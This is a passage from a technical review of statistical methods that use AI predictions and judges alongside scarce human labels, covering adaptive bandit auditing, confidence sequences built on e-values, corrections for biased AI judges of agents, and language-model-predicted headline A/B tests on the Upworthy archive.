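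Suppose the model predicts 0.8 for a type of reply that people accept half the time, and ASB measures 10% of these replies. The feedback is 0.8 for an unmeasured reply, 0.8 + 0.2/0.1 = 2.8 for a measured reply that the rater accepts, and 0.8 − 0.8/0.1 = −7.2 for one that the rater rejects. The average is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 2.8 + 0.05 × (−7.2) = 0.50, which is the true acceptance rate. The bias cancels in the same way for any h, because the residual enters with probability π and ASB divides it by π. This holds as long as π is positive and the decision to measure depends on information ASB already has, not on the unseen rating.

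ASB then subtracts 0.5 from the feedback and multiplies the result by each policy's value from the relevance calculation. High feedback on B's reply to a technical question raises the weight of the split policy and lowers the weight of A-only. Single values such as −7.2 are very noisy, so the policy weights still take longer to settle when the model is bad.

### What a small budget costs

Lee and Kosorok prove that, with high probability and apart from logarithmic factors, ASB's regret relative to the best policy on its list is at most of order

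√(KT ln N) × (1 + √(T/B)),

where K is the number of arms. The second factor is 2 when the experimenter measures every outcome and 6 when the budget covers 4% of them, so a twenty-fifth of the ratings makes the guarantee three times weaker. With a small budget, the bound works out to about √(K ln N / B) per round. The average loss then depends on how many outcomes the experimenter measures, and a longer experiment with the same number of ratings does not reduce it.

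No algorithm can avoid the factor √(T/B) in the worst case. The proof uses a constant surrogate, so an informative one may still allow lower regret.

Lee and Kosorok give an example in which it does, even though the surrogate never reveals the better arm. Two chatbot versions differ only in how they handle refunds, and a customer turns out to want a refund in a fraction q of conversations, whichever version answers. In those conversations, raters give 1 to the better version and 0 to the worse one. They give 0.5 to all other conversations. The surrogate is whether the customer wanted a refund.

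A company that sees the surrogate first can wait for a refund conversation and get a human rating for it. That one rating identifies the better version. Until then, the company guesses which version to use. Half of its guesses are wrong, and each wrong guess adds q to the regret on average. The wait lasts about 1/q rounds, so the expected regret is at most one-half, however long the experiment runs.

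A company that must decide before seeing the prediction uses most of its ratings on uninformative conversations. If a fraction q of conversations are useful, it can expect at most qB useful ratings from a budget of B. When q is 1/(2B), it has at least an even chance of finding none, and its worst-case regret over T rounds is at least T/(8B). With 100,000 rounds and 100 ratings, that is at least 125, compared with at most 0.5 for a company that waits for the prediction. The gap is this large because only one conversation in 200 is useful. If one in ten were, 100 ratings chosen without seeing the predictions would include about ten useful ones. Lee and Kosorok prove a similar gap when the useful ratings are noisy, provided the budget is at least 8 ln T, or about 92 ratings here.

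### Simulations and video recommendations

The main simulations had 8 arms, 256 policies, 100,000 rounds and a budget of 3,000 true outcomes. The policies disagreed in a third of the rounds. Outcomes differed from their average by 0.014 in nine rounds out of ten and by about 0.22 in the rest. The surrogate identified the noisy rounds but did not predict whether their outcomes would be high or low. Large residuals add the most variance when the algorithm divides them by a small chance of measurement. With an otherwise perfect model, the best use of this surrogate would cut the variance from selective measurement by about three-quarters.

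Across 64 simulated environments, ASB had substantially lower regret than versions that used only decision relevance, only the estimated error, or neither. It also beat measuring only the first 3,000 outcomes. When Lee and Kosorok made the surrogate less informative about the size of the residual, the advantage of seeing the surrogate before deciding whether to measure shrank to zero. An informative surrogate also helped more when its information was concentrated in the contexts where policies disagreed.

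The regret bound was too loose to predict any of this. Choosing the wrong arm added 0.12 to regret in each round where the policies disagreed, and no policy chose the wrong arm in the other rounds, so regret could not exceed about 4,000. The bound is about 14,000 even before including its constants and logarithmic factors.

Lee and Kosorok also replayed the KuaiRec video data. In each of 22,417 rounds, the algorithm chose one of five videos for a user, with nine policies to compare. The surrogate was whether the video played for more than seven seconds, and the true outcome was the share of the video watched, capped at 1. They compared ASB with a version that used the surrogate to predict the outcome but not to decide whether to measure it.

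ASB's advantage was clearest when the budget covered 4–8% of outcomes. At 2%, the algorithm could measure about 448 outcomes, and it used 346 (77%) in a start-up period that measured everything. That left about 100 measurements for more than 22,000 rounds, so choosing them better could hardly matter. At 4%, about 550 remained after the start-up period. At 24%, ASB and the simpler version each measured more than 5,000 outcomes, which was enough to learn from without careful selection. At some budgets ASB had lower regret during the experiment but ended with policies no better than the simpler version's, so choosing measurements carefully only helped it learn sooner.

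The scarcity in this test was artificial, because a platform that can measure whether a video played for seven seconds can also measure how long it played. Lee and Kosorok also fitted the prediction and error models beforehand on a separate part of the data. A company starting a new experiment might have to fit both models from the few ratings it buys.

### When the model is confident and wrong

Poor estimates of the model's error leave ASB's feedback unbiased but can make it much noisier. The problem is easiest to see when estimating a single average over a fixed collection of items. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) choose items for human labelling with probability proportional to the model's uncertainty about them, then average the same kind of corrected values as ASB. For a yes-or-no outcome with predicted probability p, their uncertainty score is twice the smaller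 of p and 1 − p. For numerical outcomes, they train a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors. On data from opinion research, the census and protein science, they found that the method can need over 80% fewer labels than an estimate made without predictions.

These savings depend on accurate uncertainty scores. In the earlier example, the model's typical error is 0.2 on 80% of items and 0.5 on the rest. The table shows the noise if the model estimates its error on the first group at only 0.02 and people label 10% of all items.

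| Labelling rule | Chance for confident items | Chance for doubtful items | Noise from labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| Proportional to true error | 7.7% | 19.2% | 0.68 |
| Proportional to claimed error | 1.7% | 43.1% | 1.97 |
| Claimed error, mixed with one-quarter uniform | 3.8% | 34.8% | 0.99 |
| Claimed error, geometric midpoint with uniform | 5.6% | 27.8% | 0.76 |

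Using the overconfident model's uncertainty scores to choose which items to label more than doubles the noise compared with labelling at random. Most of the confident items go unlabelled, and when one does get a label, the estimate multiplies its residual by 58. ASB's experiments used a fixed one-quarter mixture, which would prevent most of the added noise here but would still be worse than ignoring the uncertainty scores.

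*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) uses data to choose how to mix the model-based and uniform chances of labelling each item. Its preferred rule multiplies a power of one by a power of the other, then rescales the result to fit the budget. People label an initial batch of items, and the researchers use these labels to estimate the model's errors and find the mixture with the least noise. Because the error estimates may also be wrong, the method allows for a range of mistakes and picks the mixture with the least noise in the worst case. This mixture is closer to uniform labelling when the estimates are less reliable.

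Li and colleagues tested their robust method on a survey taken after the 2020 US election, estimating the share of people who approved of Joe Biden's political messaging. With a predictor trained on little data, uncertainty-based labelling was less precise than uniform labelling and varied far more between trials, while the robust method beat both. They also used GPT-4o's stated confidence to decide which texts people should label for political bias, politeness and misinformation. GPT-4o was often overconfident, which made uncertainty-based labelling unstable, but the robust method was almost never worse than either alternative. The method's guarantee holds only in large samples, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen range of mistakes can push the rule too close to uniform labelling or too far from it.

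Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, instead learn a smooth curve that sets each item's probability of being labelled from the AI's uncertainty about it. Smoothing prevents a few odd uncertainty scores from producing extreme probabilities. Their method, OPAL, chooses the curve that minimises the estimated variance for the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. If that quantity compares two groups, OPAL also sets how the labels are divided between them.

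Part of OPAL's advantage probably comes from a more suitable curve for turning the predicted probability p into a chance of labelling. An outcome with a 1% probability has a standard deviation of about 0.10, a fifth of the 0.50 for an outcome with an even chance. The rule based on the smaller of p and 1 − p makes the first only a fiftieth as likely to be labelled as the second, so it labels items with confident predictions too rarely even when the model's probabilities are correct.

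In a test on 19,596 chest X-ray cases, Ma and Candès compared the odds of an enlarged heart in patients under and over 40. OPAL's estimate was as precise as one made without predictions from nearly three times as many expert labels. Some of that gain came from the predictions, since uniform labelling with predictions also beat labels alone. In a smaller breast cancer study with a weaker classifier, labelling in proportion to uncertainty was hardly more precise than using labels alone, but OPAL still improved precision. On 2,300 news headlines that people had labelled for their stance on global warming, OPAL chose its labels in a single batch and still beat a proportional rule that updated as labels arrived.

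OPAL can't fully make up for poor uncertainty estimates. In a simulation, it used about 2,000 labels to achieve the precision of 3,500 labels when it was given the true uncertainties, and of 2,750 when it had to estimate them. Its basic version also calculates uncertainty from the model's own probabilities, so its estimates can be too low when the model is confidently wrong about a whole class of items. The most direct way to detect such errors is to have humans label a random batch first, though this uses part of the budget, as ASB's start-up period did.

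### Confidence intervals after an adaptive experiment

A company may also want to know how good each version was, with a margin of error. Ordinary confidence intervals can fail after a bandit experiment. If version B does badly early on by chance, the algorithm stops using it, so no later data can correct its low average.

*Prediction-Powered Adaptive Inference with Pretrained AI Models for Contextual Bandits* (ICML 2026) gives a correction for this setting. The correction combines the outcomes from the experiment with predictions for a separate pool of unlabelled cases, and uses the data to set the weight on the predictions, as PPI++ does. In large samples, its confidence intervals are valid under mild conditions on how the algorithm chose its arms, and its estimate is never less precise than one from the true outcomes alone.

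Sargent and colleagues measured how much such a correction matters for ranking ten language models. They used a reward model to simulate 10,000 human votes, and after a start-up phase, 90% of the comparisons were between models ranked in the top five at the time. They built intervals meant to contain the true difference between two models 90% of the time. Without weighting the votes, the intervals for some pairs contained it as little as 40% of the time. Intervals from PPI++, which assumes a fixed sampling scheme, never contained it for at least one pair. Dividing by the chance that each comparison was chosen raised the rate to about 88%, and adding the AI judge's predictions then cut the mean squared error by 36%. In another test, where the algorithm concentrated on models that might be the best, the predictions raised the share of trials in which it correctly certified the winner from 52%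 to 74%.

The weighting works only if every comparison has a reasonable chance of being made. An experimenter who uses ASB and wants reliable intervals for every arm must therefore set two minimum probabilities before the experiment starts, one for choosing each arm and one for measuring its outcome. These minimums increase regret somewhat.

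## Stopping an evaluation early as human labels arrive

A company that pays for each human rating would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But an ordinary 95% interval is reliable only if the company chooses the sample size in advance. Suppose version A's true acceptance rate is exactly its target of 60%. The company calculates an interval after 500 ratings and another after 1,000, and concludes that A is off target if either interval excludes 60%. Each interval has a 5% chance of being wrong. Because the second interval includes the first 500 ratings, the errors partly overlap, and the chance that at least one interval is wrong is 8.3%. With ten equally spaced checks, that chance is about 19%.

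*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) simulated studies that checked a comparison with no true difference 100 times, and 37.6% of the studies produced a false positive. With no limit on the sample size, the rate reaches 100% (*Always Valid Inference*, 2015). *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) simulated audits of an AI judge and recalculated an ordinary confidence interval after every item, up to 3,000 items. The interval contained the truth at every look in only 53.5% of runs. A confidence sequence, a series of intervals designed to contain the truth at all looks, did so in 99.5% of runs, though its intervals were wider.

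### Betting against a claimed average

Many confidence sequences rely on e-values. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. An e-value is easiest to think of as a gambler's money.

An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that people accept 60% of version D's replies. Each rejected reply multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5, and each accepted reply multiplies it by 2/3. If the claim is true, the average multiplier is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 1, so the game is fair. Even a gambler who stopped on reaching $20 would finish with at most $1 on average, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. This bound is an instance of Ville's inequality. It lets the company check after every rating and reject the claim when the gambler reaches $20,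 with at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting a true claim.

The gambler passes $20 when rejections outnumber acceptances by eight. If the claim is true, the chance that this ever happens is (2/3)⁸, or 3.9%. But people accept only 40% of D's replies, so the lead of rejections over acceptances grows by an average of 0.2 per rating, and the gambler passes $20 after 40 ratings on average. A fixed-size test with an 80% chance of detecting a five-point shortfall would need about 760 ratings, even for a version as poor as D.

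The same bets would lose money against version B, whose true rate is 55%, because acceptances still outnumber rejections. Smaller bets would win, but even the best size would take about 580 ratings. The gambler doesn't know the true rate, so he usually divides the money among bets of several sizes in both directions. To get a confidence sequence, the company runs a separate game for every possible acceptance rate and keeps the rates where the gambler has less than $20.

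### Adding predictions to the bet

In general, each bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + b(score − m), where m is the claimed average and b is the size of the bet, which can be negative. In the example, b is −5/6 and the score is the human rating. To use AI predictions, the company replaces the rating with ASB's corrected value, which combines the prediction with the weighted residual from any audit. The corrected value has the same average as the human rating, so the game is still fair.

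*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) applies the correction to the multiplier itself, so the correction also works in other tests that use e-values, such as tests for a change in a deployed model's performance. The company can also retrain the predictor as labels arrive, as long as each prediction uses only earlier labels.

Rare audits limit the size of the bets. In the earlier ASB example, an audited reply that the rater accepted had a corrected value of 2.8, which would make the bet against version D multiply the gambler's money by −0.83. Ville's inequality holds only if the gambler's money never falls below zero, so Ameur and colleagues keep every bet smaller than the lowest audit probability. If that probability is 10%, the largest bet is about an eighth of the one against version D.

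### How AAELI chooses audits and uses predictions

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu et al., 2026) combines such bets with a rule for choosing which items to audit with a human label. Items arrive one at a time with scores from several AI judges. The method, AAELI, audits at random until it has about 30 human labels. After that, a model trained on past audits estimates the mean and standard deviation of each item's human label. AAELI audits the item with probability proportional to that standard deviation, subject to a minimum probability and an overall budget.

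AAELI also learns how much weight to give the predictions, whereas the corrected value above always gives them a weight of 1. It uses empirical likelihood, which reweights the items as evenly as possible so that the audited ones have the same average prediction as the whole stream. Gao and colleagues prove that learning the weight from past items loses almost no information in long experiments. Learning the weight doesn't weaken the guarantee either, because AAELI fixes each bet before the corresponding label arrives.

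Gao and colleagues tested AAELI on three collections of human labels, using GPT-6-Luna, Claude-Haiku-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as judges. On Chatbot Arena, they estimated how often a larger DeepSeek model agrees with human votes. On the other two, they estimated the average political leaning of news articles and the share of headlines containing misinformation. The strongest competitor was RASI, the robust sampling method of Li, Zrnic and Candès, which Gao and colleagues converted into a confidence sequence. The table gives the number of human labels needed for an interval 0.10 wide. The last column gives the number calculated for an ordinary 95% interval from a random sample whose size is fixed in advance.

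| Task | AAELI | RASI | Fixed-size sample, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with Chatbot Arena votes | 870 | 1,100 | 362 |
| Political leaning of articles | 483 | 566 | at most 384 |
| Misinformation in headlines | 616 | 742 | 380 |

AAELI needed 15–21% fewer labels than RASI, but more than an ordinary fixed-size sample with no AI. Being able to stop at any time therefore added more labels than the predictions saved. AAELI can also produce an interval for a fixed sample size. In a simulation, this interval was 0.070 wide with about 500 labels, while the confidence sequence needed 620 labels to reach a width of 0.10. A company that only wants a given precision is better off fixing the sample size in advance. Early stopping is worth the extra labels when the decision depends on the estimate and the answer may be obvious early, as with version D.

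In the same simulation, the other methods needed 734 to 1,121 labels for a width of 0.10. Most of AAELI's advantage seems to come from how it uses predictions rather than how it chooses audits. With purely random audits, it needed 36% fewer labels than betting on the standard correction to reach a width of 0.07. At a width of 0.06, its audit rule needed only about 10% fewer labels than random audits. Auditing the items on which the judges disagreed most was much worse than auditing at random, because disagreement was a poor indicator of how hard the human label was to predict.

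### Three stress tests

Gao and colleagues then made the simulated judges worse in three ways. The first was to shift every judge's scores upwards, so a judge that would have given an item a 50% chance of a positive label gave it 82%. This shift does little harm because AAELI's model can learn it from the audits.

The second test raised the correlation between the judges' errors from 0.16 to 0.82. Averaging three judges reduces the error variance by about 56% at a correlation of 0.16, but only about 12% at 0.82. In the last test, all the judges misread a hidden factor in the same way on about 8% of items. Their scores on those items fell when they should have risen, and comparing the judges with one another would not have revealed the problem.

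In all three tests, AAELI's intervals contained the truth at every look in at least 95% of runs, and AAELI needed the fewest labels. The guarantee holds because every item has a known chance of being audited, including the 8% on which all the judges fail. But the residuals on those items are larger, which makes the corrected values noisier. As a result, the gambler's money grows more slowly, and the company needs more labels to reach the same precision.

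### Relying less on a poor judge

*Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (Park, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) presents R-AutoEval+, which tests whether a model's average loss is below a limit. It takes a random sample of labelled items as given and adjusts only how much it relies on the AI judge. The method splits its starting money equally among several simultaneous bets, each giving the judge a different weight between 0 and 1. With ten bets and a dollar, for example, each bet would start with 10 cents. The bets never share money, so the weights that have earned the most gain a larger share of the combined total.

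In one simulation, the model failed on 10% of items and the limit was 12%. The best weight settled near 0.9 for a judge that was right 99% of the time, 0.5 for one that was right 90% of the time, and 0 for one that was right 70% of the time. The formula for the corrected mean gives similar values of 0.83, 0.44 and 0.15.

R-AutoEval+ limits the chance of approving a model that fails the test to a level the company chooses, at any sample size. Park and colleagues also prove that, on average, it needs no more labels than the better of two simpler methods, one that doesn't use the judge and one that always gives it full weight. This second guarantee applies only when the company demands very high confidence, because dividing the money among the gamblers can increase the number of labels needed. At 90% confidence, the gamblers together must reach $10. If only one of them wins, that gambler has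 to turn 10 cents into $10, which could take twice as many labels as turning an undivided $1 into $10. At 99.9% confidence, dividing the money increases the number of labels by at most about a third.

Park and colleagues used R-AutoEval+ to choose the smallest compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B that lost no more than 10% of the original's performance on trivia questions, with a larger Llama model as the judge. Choosing by the judge's uncorrected scores, or by a plain average of the labelled results, sometimes led to models that lost more than the limit. Giving the corrected judge full weight kept losses within the limit but could lead to a larger model than using labels alone. With a good judge, R-AutoEval+ led to smaller models than either using labels alone or giving the corrected judge full weight. When the researchers compressed the judge itself to about 4 bits per weight, R-AutoEval+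 did about as well as using labels alone. The researchers also used it to find shorter prompts that met an accuracy target, and they report similar results for choosing how much reasoning a model should do.

### When people make the same mistake as the AI

AAELI's guarantee applies to the average human label, and Gao and colleagues assume the labels contain no errors. Random disagreement between raters averages out, but audits can't correct a bias the raters share with the AI. Suppose 8% of version A's replies sound convincing but get the refund policy wrong, like those described earlier. If the AI accepts these replies and the raters reject them, audits correct the estimate. If the raters accept them too, the residuals for these replies are zero and the estimate settles at 60%, although only 52% of all version A's replies deserve acceptance.

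Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, study this problem for single labels. Their method decides whether to accept a label, have another person or AI check it, get a new label, send it to an arbiter, or leave the item unresolved. The reviewers may share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

Suppose a reviewer supports a correct label 73% of the time and an incorrect one 27% of the time, but a shared bias, when present, raises the second figure to 73%. Checks made under that bias can't distinguish a correct label from an incorrect one that the bias favours. Suppose also that the label starts with a 60% chance of being correct, and seven of ten checks support it. Treating the checks as independent raises that chance to 98.8%. Allowing a 30% chance that the bias is present gives about 77%, and further checks of the same kind could raise it only to about 78%. The 30% has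 to come from outside knowledge or a more independent source, because it can't be estimated from these checks.

Real AI judges can come close to this situation. LLMBar, a test of AI judges against human preferences, includes a set of deliberately misleading comparisons. On that set, later judgements supported the initial choice 68.8% of the time when it was correct and 68.5% of the time when it was incorrect, so they gave almost no information about whether it was correct.

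Yang and colleagues tested an arbiter on 40 factual claims, eight of which started with the wrong label. The AI models that checked and relabelled the claims were given a background text that could be misleading. The arbiter, a different AI model, wasn't given that text and looked up its own evidence. One false claim was that *The Hobbit* was not published on September 21, 1937. The background text gave the date as September 22, and both the check and the new label wrongly supported the claim. JABER estimated a 76% chance that the new label was correct but still sent it to the arbiter, which restored the right answer.

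JABER made no errors on the 40 claims, while a version that treated the checks as independent made one. A difference of one claim is weak evidence for the planning method, and a sequence of steps fixed in advance did as well as JABER. The *Hobbit* case shows how an arbiter can help when it doesn't depend on the same faulty source. No people took part in this test, and two AI models may still share errors from their training data.

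In the refund example, the company could ask staff who know the policy to check 50 randomly chosen replies. If the raters wrongly accept 8% of all replies, the staff would have a 98% chance of finding at least one of these mistakes. Their estimate of this rate would have a standard error of about four percentage points, so they would need to check several hundred replies to correct the acceptance rate precisely. The correction is the same as before, with the ordinary raters in place of the AI judge.

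### Carrying an old correction over to a new system

Companies often measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new system. Ameur and colleagues examine this practice for AI agents, which complete tasks through actions such as searching the web or running code. The judge reads the record of these actions, called a trajectory, and the judge's accuracy may depend on what the agent did. They cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84–88% of successes among the shortest third of trajectories but only 18–48% among the longest third.

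Suppose a judge recognises 90% of successes and 70% of failures on the trajectories used to measure its error rates. A new agent succeeds on 60% of its tasks but takes longer routes, and the judge recognises only 70% of its successes and still 70% of its failures. The judge then marks 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of the attempts as successes. The error-rate formula from medicine gives an estimated success rate of (0.54 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 40%. The new agent would therefore rank below an agent that succeeds on 50% of its tasks and whose trajectories resemble those used to measure the error rates.

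Running the judge several times and taking a majority vote can make this worse. If the judge correctly labels 40% of successes on long trajectories, a majority vote over three independent runs correctly labels only 35%.

The company can safely reuse the old labels if three conditions hold. The judge must treat trajectories of the same kind the same way, whichever agent produced them. The old labels must include both successes and failures for every kind of trajectory the new agent produces. The judge must be informative on each kind. The company can then correct each kind separately and average the results, weighting each kind by its share of the new agent's trajectories.

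Correcting a new agent's success rate with old labels takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided simulated trajectories into 48 kinds by length, type of task and use of tools, and required at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures for each. With 600 old labels, the kinds that met this minimum made up only 21% of the new agent's trajectories. With 4,800, they made up 80%, but the corrected success rate was still wrong by 7.7 percentage points on average. Labelling a random 12% of the new agent's trajectories reduced the average error to about 2 points. When there are no old labels to use and no budget for new ones, they recommend reporting a range for the success rate. In one example the range was 44.5% to 64.5%, and the true rate was 52.5%.

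In a simulated contest among four agents, reusing a single pair of error rates gave the wrong ranking in all 250 trials, even though those rates were the exact averages for the original trajectories. The bias reached as much as 24.5 points, while fresh random audits kept it below 0.3 points. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that these results are partly synthetic and that the method still needs testing on real agents with live judges.

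A company that wants to stop these audits early needs a separate confidence sequence for each agent and a stricter threshold. With four agents and an overall error rate of 5%, each gambler has to reach $80 instead of $20. The guarantee also assumes that the agents don't change and that the company draws tasks independently. When a developer updates an agent, its success rate may change, so the company has to start a new sequence for that agent with new audits.

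## Replacing readers with a language model in headline tests

A company that changes its product every week would rather not collect new human results for every change. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026), by three researchers at Spotify, examines when such a company could do without them. In an ordinary A/B test, a company shows two versions of something to randomly chosen groups of users and compares their responses. In the test the paper studies, a language model predicts the responses, no user sees either version, and the only human results come from earlier experiments.

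Persson and colleagues tried this on headlines from Upworthy, an American media site. In *The Upworthy Research Archive*, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) published all 32,487 tests that the site ran between January 2013 and April 2015. Upworthy's software randomly showed each visitor one of several headline-and-image combinations for an article and counted the clicks, until an editor stopped the test and picked a version to publish. Matias and colleagues later warned in a correction that the randomisation had probably failed in up to 7,004 tests, so Persson and colleagues dropped the affected ones. They took the two most-viewed headlines from each remaining test, which gave 3,603 pairs.

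In 417 of these pairs, only one headline was a question. Per 10,000 views, the questions got 11.6 fewer clicks on average, against an archive-wide average of about 152 clicks.

The researchers then asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to predict each headline's click rate among typical Facebook users of the time, and averaged ten answers per headline. The predicted effect of a question was −4.5 clicks per 10,000 views, or 39% of the effect measured with human readers. The model got the direction right but greatly underestimated the harm. The prompt also described the wrong setting, a Facebook feed, when the tests ran on Upworthy's own pages.

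### Converting predictions into clicks

Predictions on the wrong scale can still be useful if past experiments show how to convert them, which is called calibration. Suppose past headlines predicted to get 80 clicks per 10,000 views got 120, and those predicted to get 100 got 160. A new test compares a statement predicted at 100 with a question predicted at 80. The estimated effect of using the question instead of the statement is −20 clicks with the raw predictions and −40 with the converted ones. Like the residuals in earlier sections, calibration uses human results to correct bias, but those results come from other experiments, so it needs two further conditions.

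The first condition, surrogacy, requires that among headlines with the same prediction and the same background characteristics, such as length, the version readers saw doesn't help predict their clicks. Suppose the model predicts 100 clicks for both a new statement and a new question, but readers find the question irritating, so it gets 120 clicks and the statement gets 160. Calibration turns equal predictions into equal click estimates, so it estimates the effect of using a question as zero instead of −40 clicks. A new app feature could violate surrogacy in the same way if it slowed the app down and the model was given only screenshots.

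The second condition, comparability, is that a given prediction corresponds to the same click rate in the new experiment as in the old ones. Matias and colleagues describe how other publishers copied Upworthy's style and how Facebook later made such headlines less visible. Suppose readers tire of the style, so that headlines predicted at 100 now get 120 clicks and those predicted at 80 get 100. The true effect of the question is now −20, but the old calibration gives −40. The estimated effect would still have been right if both click rates had fallen by the same amount.

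Comparability also requires past cases that resemble the new one. A company that has only tested headlines has no basis for calibrating predictions about a new pricing plan. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* points out that changing the model can also break comparability, because the old calibration was based on the old model's predictions. Writing headlines specifically to get high predictions can break it too.

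When surrogacy and comparability both hold, the experimenter can convert each prediction into an expected click rate, average these rates for each version, and subtract one average from the other. Surrogacy justifies using the same conversion for both versions, and comparability justifies learning that conversion from past experiments.

### Why more predictions do not fix the bias

If either condition fails, the estimate is biased. In the example of the irritating question, even a million predictions would still give an estimated effect of zero.

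In one of Persson and colleagues' simulations, the raw predictions gave an effect of 0.75 when the true effect was 0.30, so the correct multiplier was 0.4. Calibration recovered 0.30 almost exactly when both conditions held. If the correct multiplier in the new experiment had been only 0.2, the true effect would have been 0.15. The old calibration would still have given 0.30, twice the true effect, and generating more predictions would not have reduced the error.

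Asking several models doesn't necessarily help either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, had Gemini 3 Flash choose the winners of 330 real web-page tests from screenshots. Its agreement with the results was 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judges that used different models or prompts agreed with one another at 0.74 to 0.88 but with the real results at only about 0.2, so a panel of 16 votes contained about as much information as two independent votes. Fifteen human experts also agreed with one another much more than with the results, and did no better than chance.

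Averaging several answers from one model does help with a different problem. The model's answers vary at random, so a headline with a high prediction may only have received an unusually high answer. Calibration on single answers therefore underestimates how strongly clicks rise with the model's typical prediction. For a straight-line calibration, the estimated effect shrinks by the factor

V / (V + s²/K),

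where V is the variance of the model's typical predictions between headlines with the same background characteristics, s² is the variance of its repeated answers to one headline, and K is the number of answers averaged. If V and s² are equal, one answer recovers half of the effect and ten recover 91%. In a simulation with very noisy answers, the average estimate was about 0.02 with one answer and 0.28 with 200, against a true effect of 0.30.

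On the Upworthy data, most of the improvement came from the first few answers. Random noise in the answers can't explain the raw predictions' shortfall, although Persson and colleagues also attribute it to noise. Such noise doesn't shrink a plain difference between two averages, so the expected raw effect is the same with one answer per headline as with ten. The model's predictions must have consistently understated how much questions put readers off.

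### How much calibration recovered

The researchers compared three ways of calibrating the predictions. Ordinary least squares fits a straight-line relationship, while random forests and boosted trees combine many decision trees and can fit curves. All three also used the headline's length, the week of the test and the number of versions in it. The researchers applied each calibration only to tests they had not used to fit it. The last column gives the distance from the human effect in standard errors of the difference.

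| Estimate | Effect of a question, clicks per 10,000 views | Share of the human effect | Distance from the human effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | −11.6 | 100% | |
| Raw predictions | −4.5 | 39% | 2.7 |
| Least squares | −5.6 | 48% | 2.3 |
| Random forest | −7.9 | 68% | 1.2 |
| Boosted trees | −7.2 | 62% | 1.4 |

The two tree-based methods missed about a third of the human effect. Persson and colleagues conclude that these methods closed the gap, and both estimates did fall within sampling error of the human effect. But the estimates were less precise than the one from least squares, which makes it easier to fall within sampling error. For the random forest, a 95% interval for the shortfall runs from below zero to about 10 clicks, so the method may recover the whole effect or miss most of it.

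Some of the improvement may come from headline length rather than the language model. Questions and statements can differ in length, so the calibration could capture part of the effect from length alone. Running the same calibration without the model's predictions would show how much they add.

The researchers also checked whether gpt-4o-mini had memorised the archive. They gave it the first four words of 300 headlines, and it almost never completed them correctly. This makes it unlikely that its predictions relied on memorised click rates for individual headlines, though its training data could still have included text about which kinds of Upworthy headlines did well.

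### Checking the calibration on later tests

Researchers can detect a wrong calibration by testing it on past experiments. Persson and colleagues fitted each calibration to the first 333 question tests by date and used it to predict click rates in the last 84. The real click rate was 20 clicks per 10,000 views higher than least squares predicted, a gap of 3.8 standard errors. The gaps were 1.6 standard errors for the random forest and 1.4 for boosted trees, so only least squares failed the check.

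This check compared the overall level of clicks, although Spotify's article describes it as a check of treatment effects. A calibration that gave every headline the average click rate could pass it while estimating every effect as zero. Checking questions and statements separately, as the test in the paper's theory section does, would be more informative.

Even a calibration that passes the stricter check may fail for a new kind of change. Suppose the company next tests headlines that name a celebrity, and readers react to the name in a way the model doesn't predict. Earlier tests of question headlines don't show how readers will react to a celebrity's name. Persson and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify surrogacy for a truly new treatment without human outcomes. The method is therefore hardest to justify for new ideas, where a substitute for testing would be most useful.

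They also derive a worst-case limit on the error when the new data only partly overlap with the old. For the later Upworthy tests the limit was 3.30, which is uninformative because two effects on a click rate can't differ by more than 2. The overlap was small at least partly because the calibration used the week of the test, and later tests come from new weeks.

### When a substitute can be good enough

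Spotify calls the Upworthy archive a near-ideal case for replacing readers with a language model, because the changes being tested are short texts and thousands of similar tests are available. But Persson and colleagues estimated the average effect of a question in the headline across 417 tests, whereas an editor wants to know which headline will win today's test.

*LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) tested how often language models could pick the best headline, using the same archive. Random guessing would have picked it in 33% of tests. GPT-4 picked it in 38–40%, and a small Llama model fine-tuned on about 12,000 past tests picked it in 47%. These models are old, but Dooskin's weak results came from a much newer one.

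A model that is usually wrong about which headline will win can still be worth using when there is little time to test. News articles go stale within a day or two, and during part of that time a test shows readers poor headlines. In simulations with few views per headline, publishing the fine-tuned model's top-ranked headline earned 8–9% more clicks than running an A/B test and then publishing the winner. With more views, the A/B test earned more clicks.

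The researchers' algorithm, LOLA, combines the two approaches. It treats a predicted click rate of 1% as if, say, 1,000 earlier readers had produced 10 clicks, then adds real clicks as they arrive. The number of imaginary readers is fixed, so data from real readers eventually outweighs a bad prediction. LOLA earned as many clicks as the headline with the highest predicted click rate in short tests, and 4–5% more in long ones.

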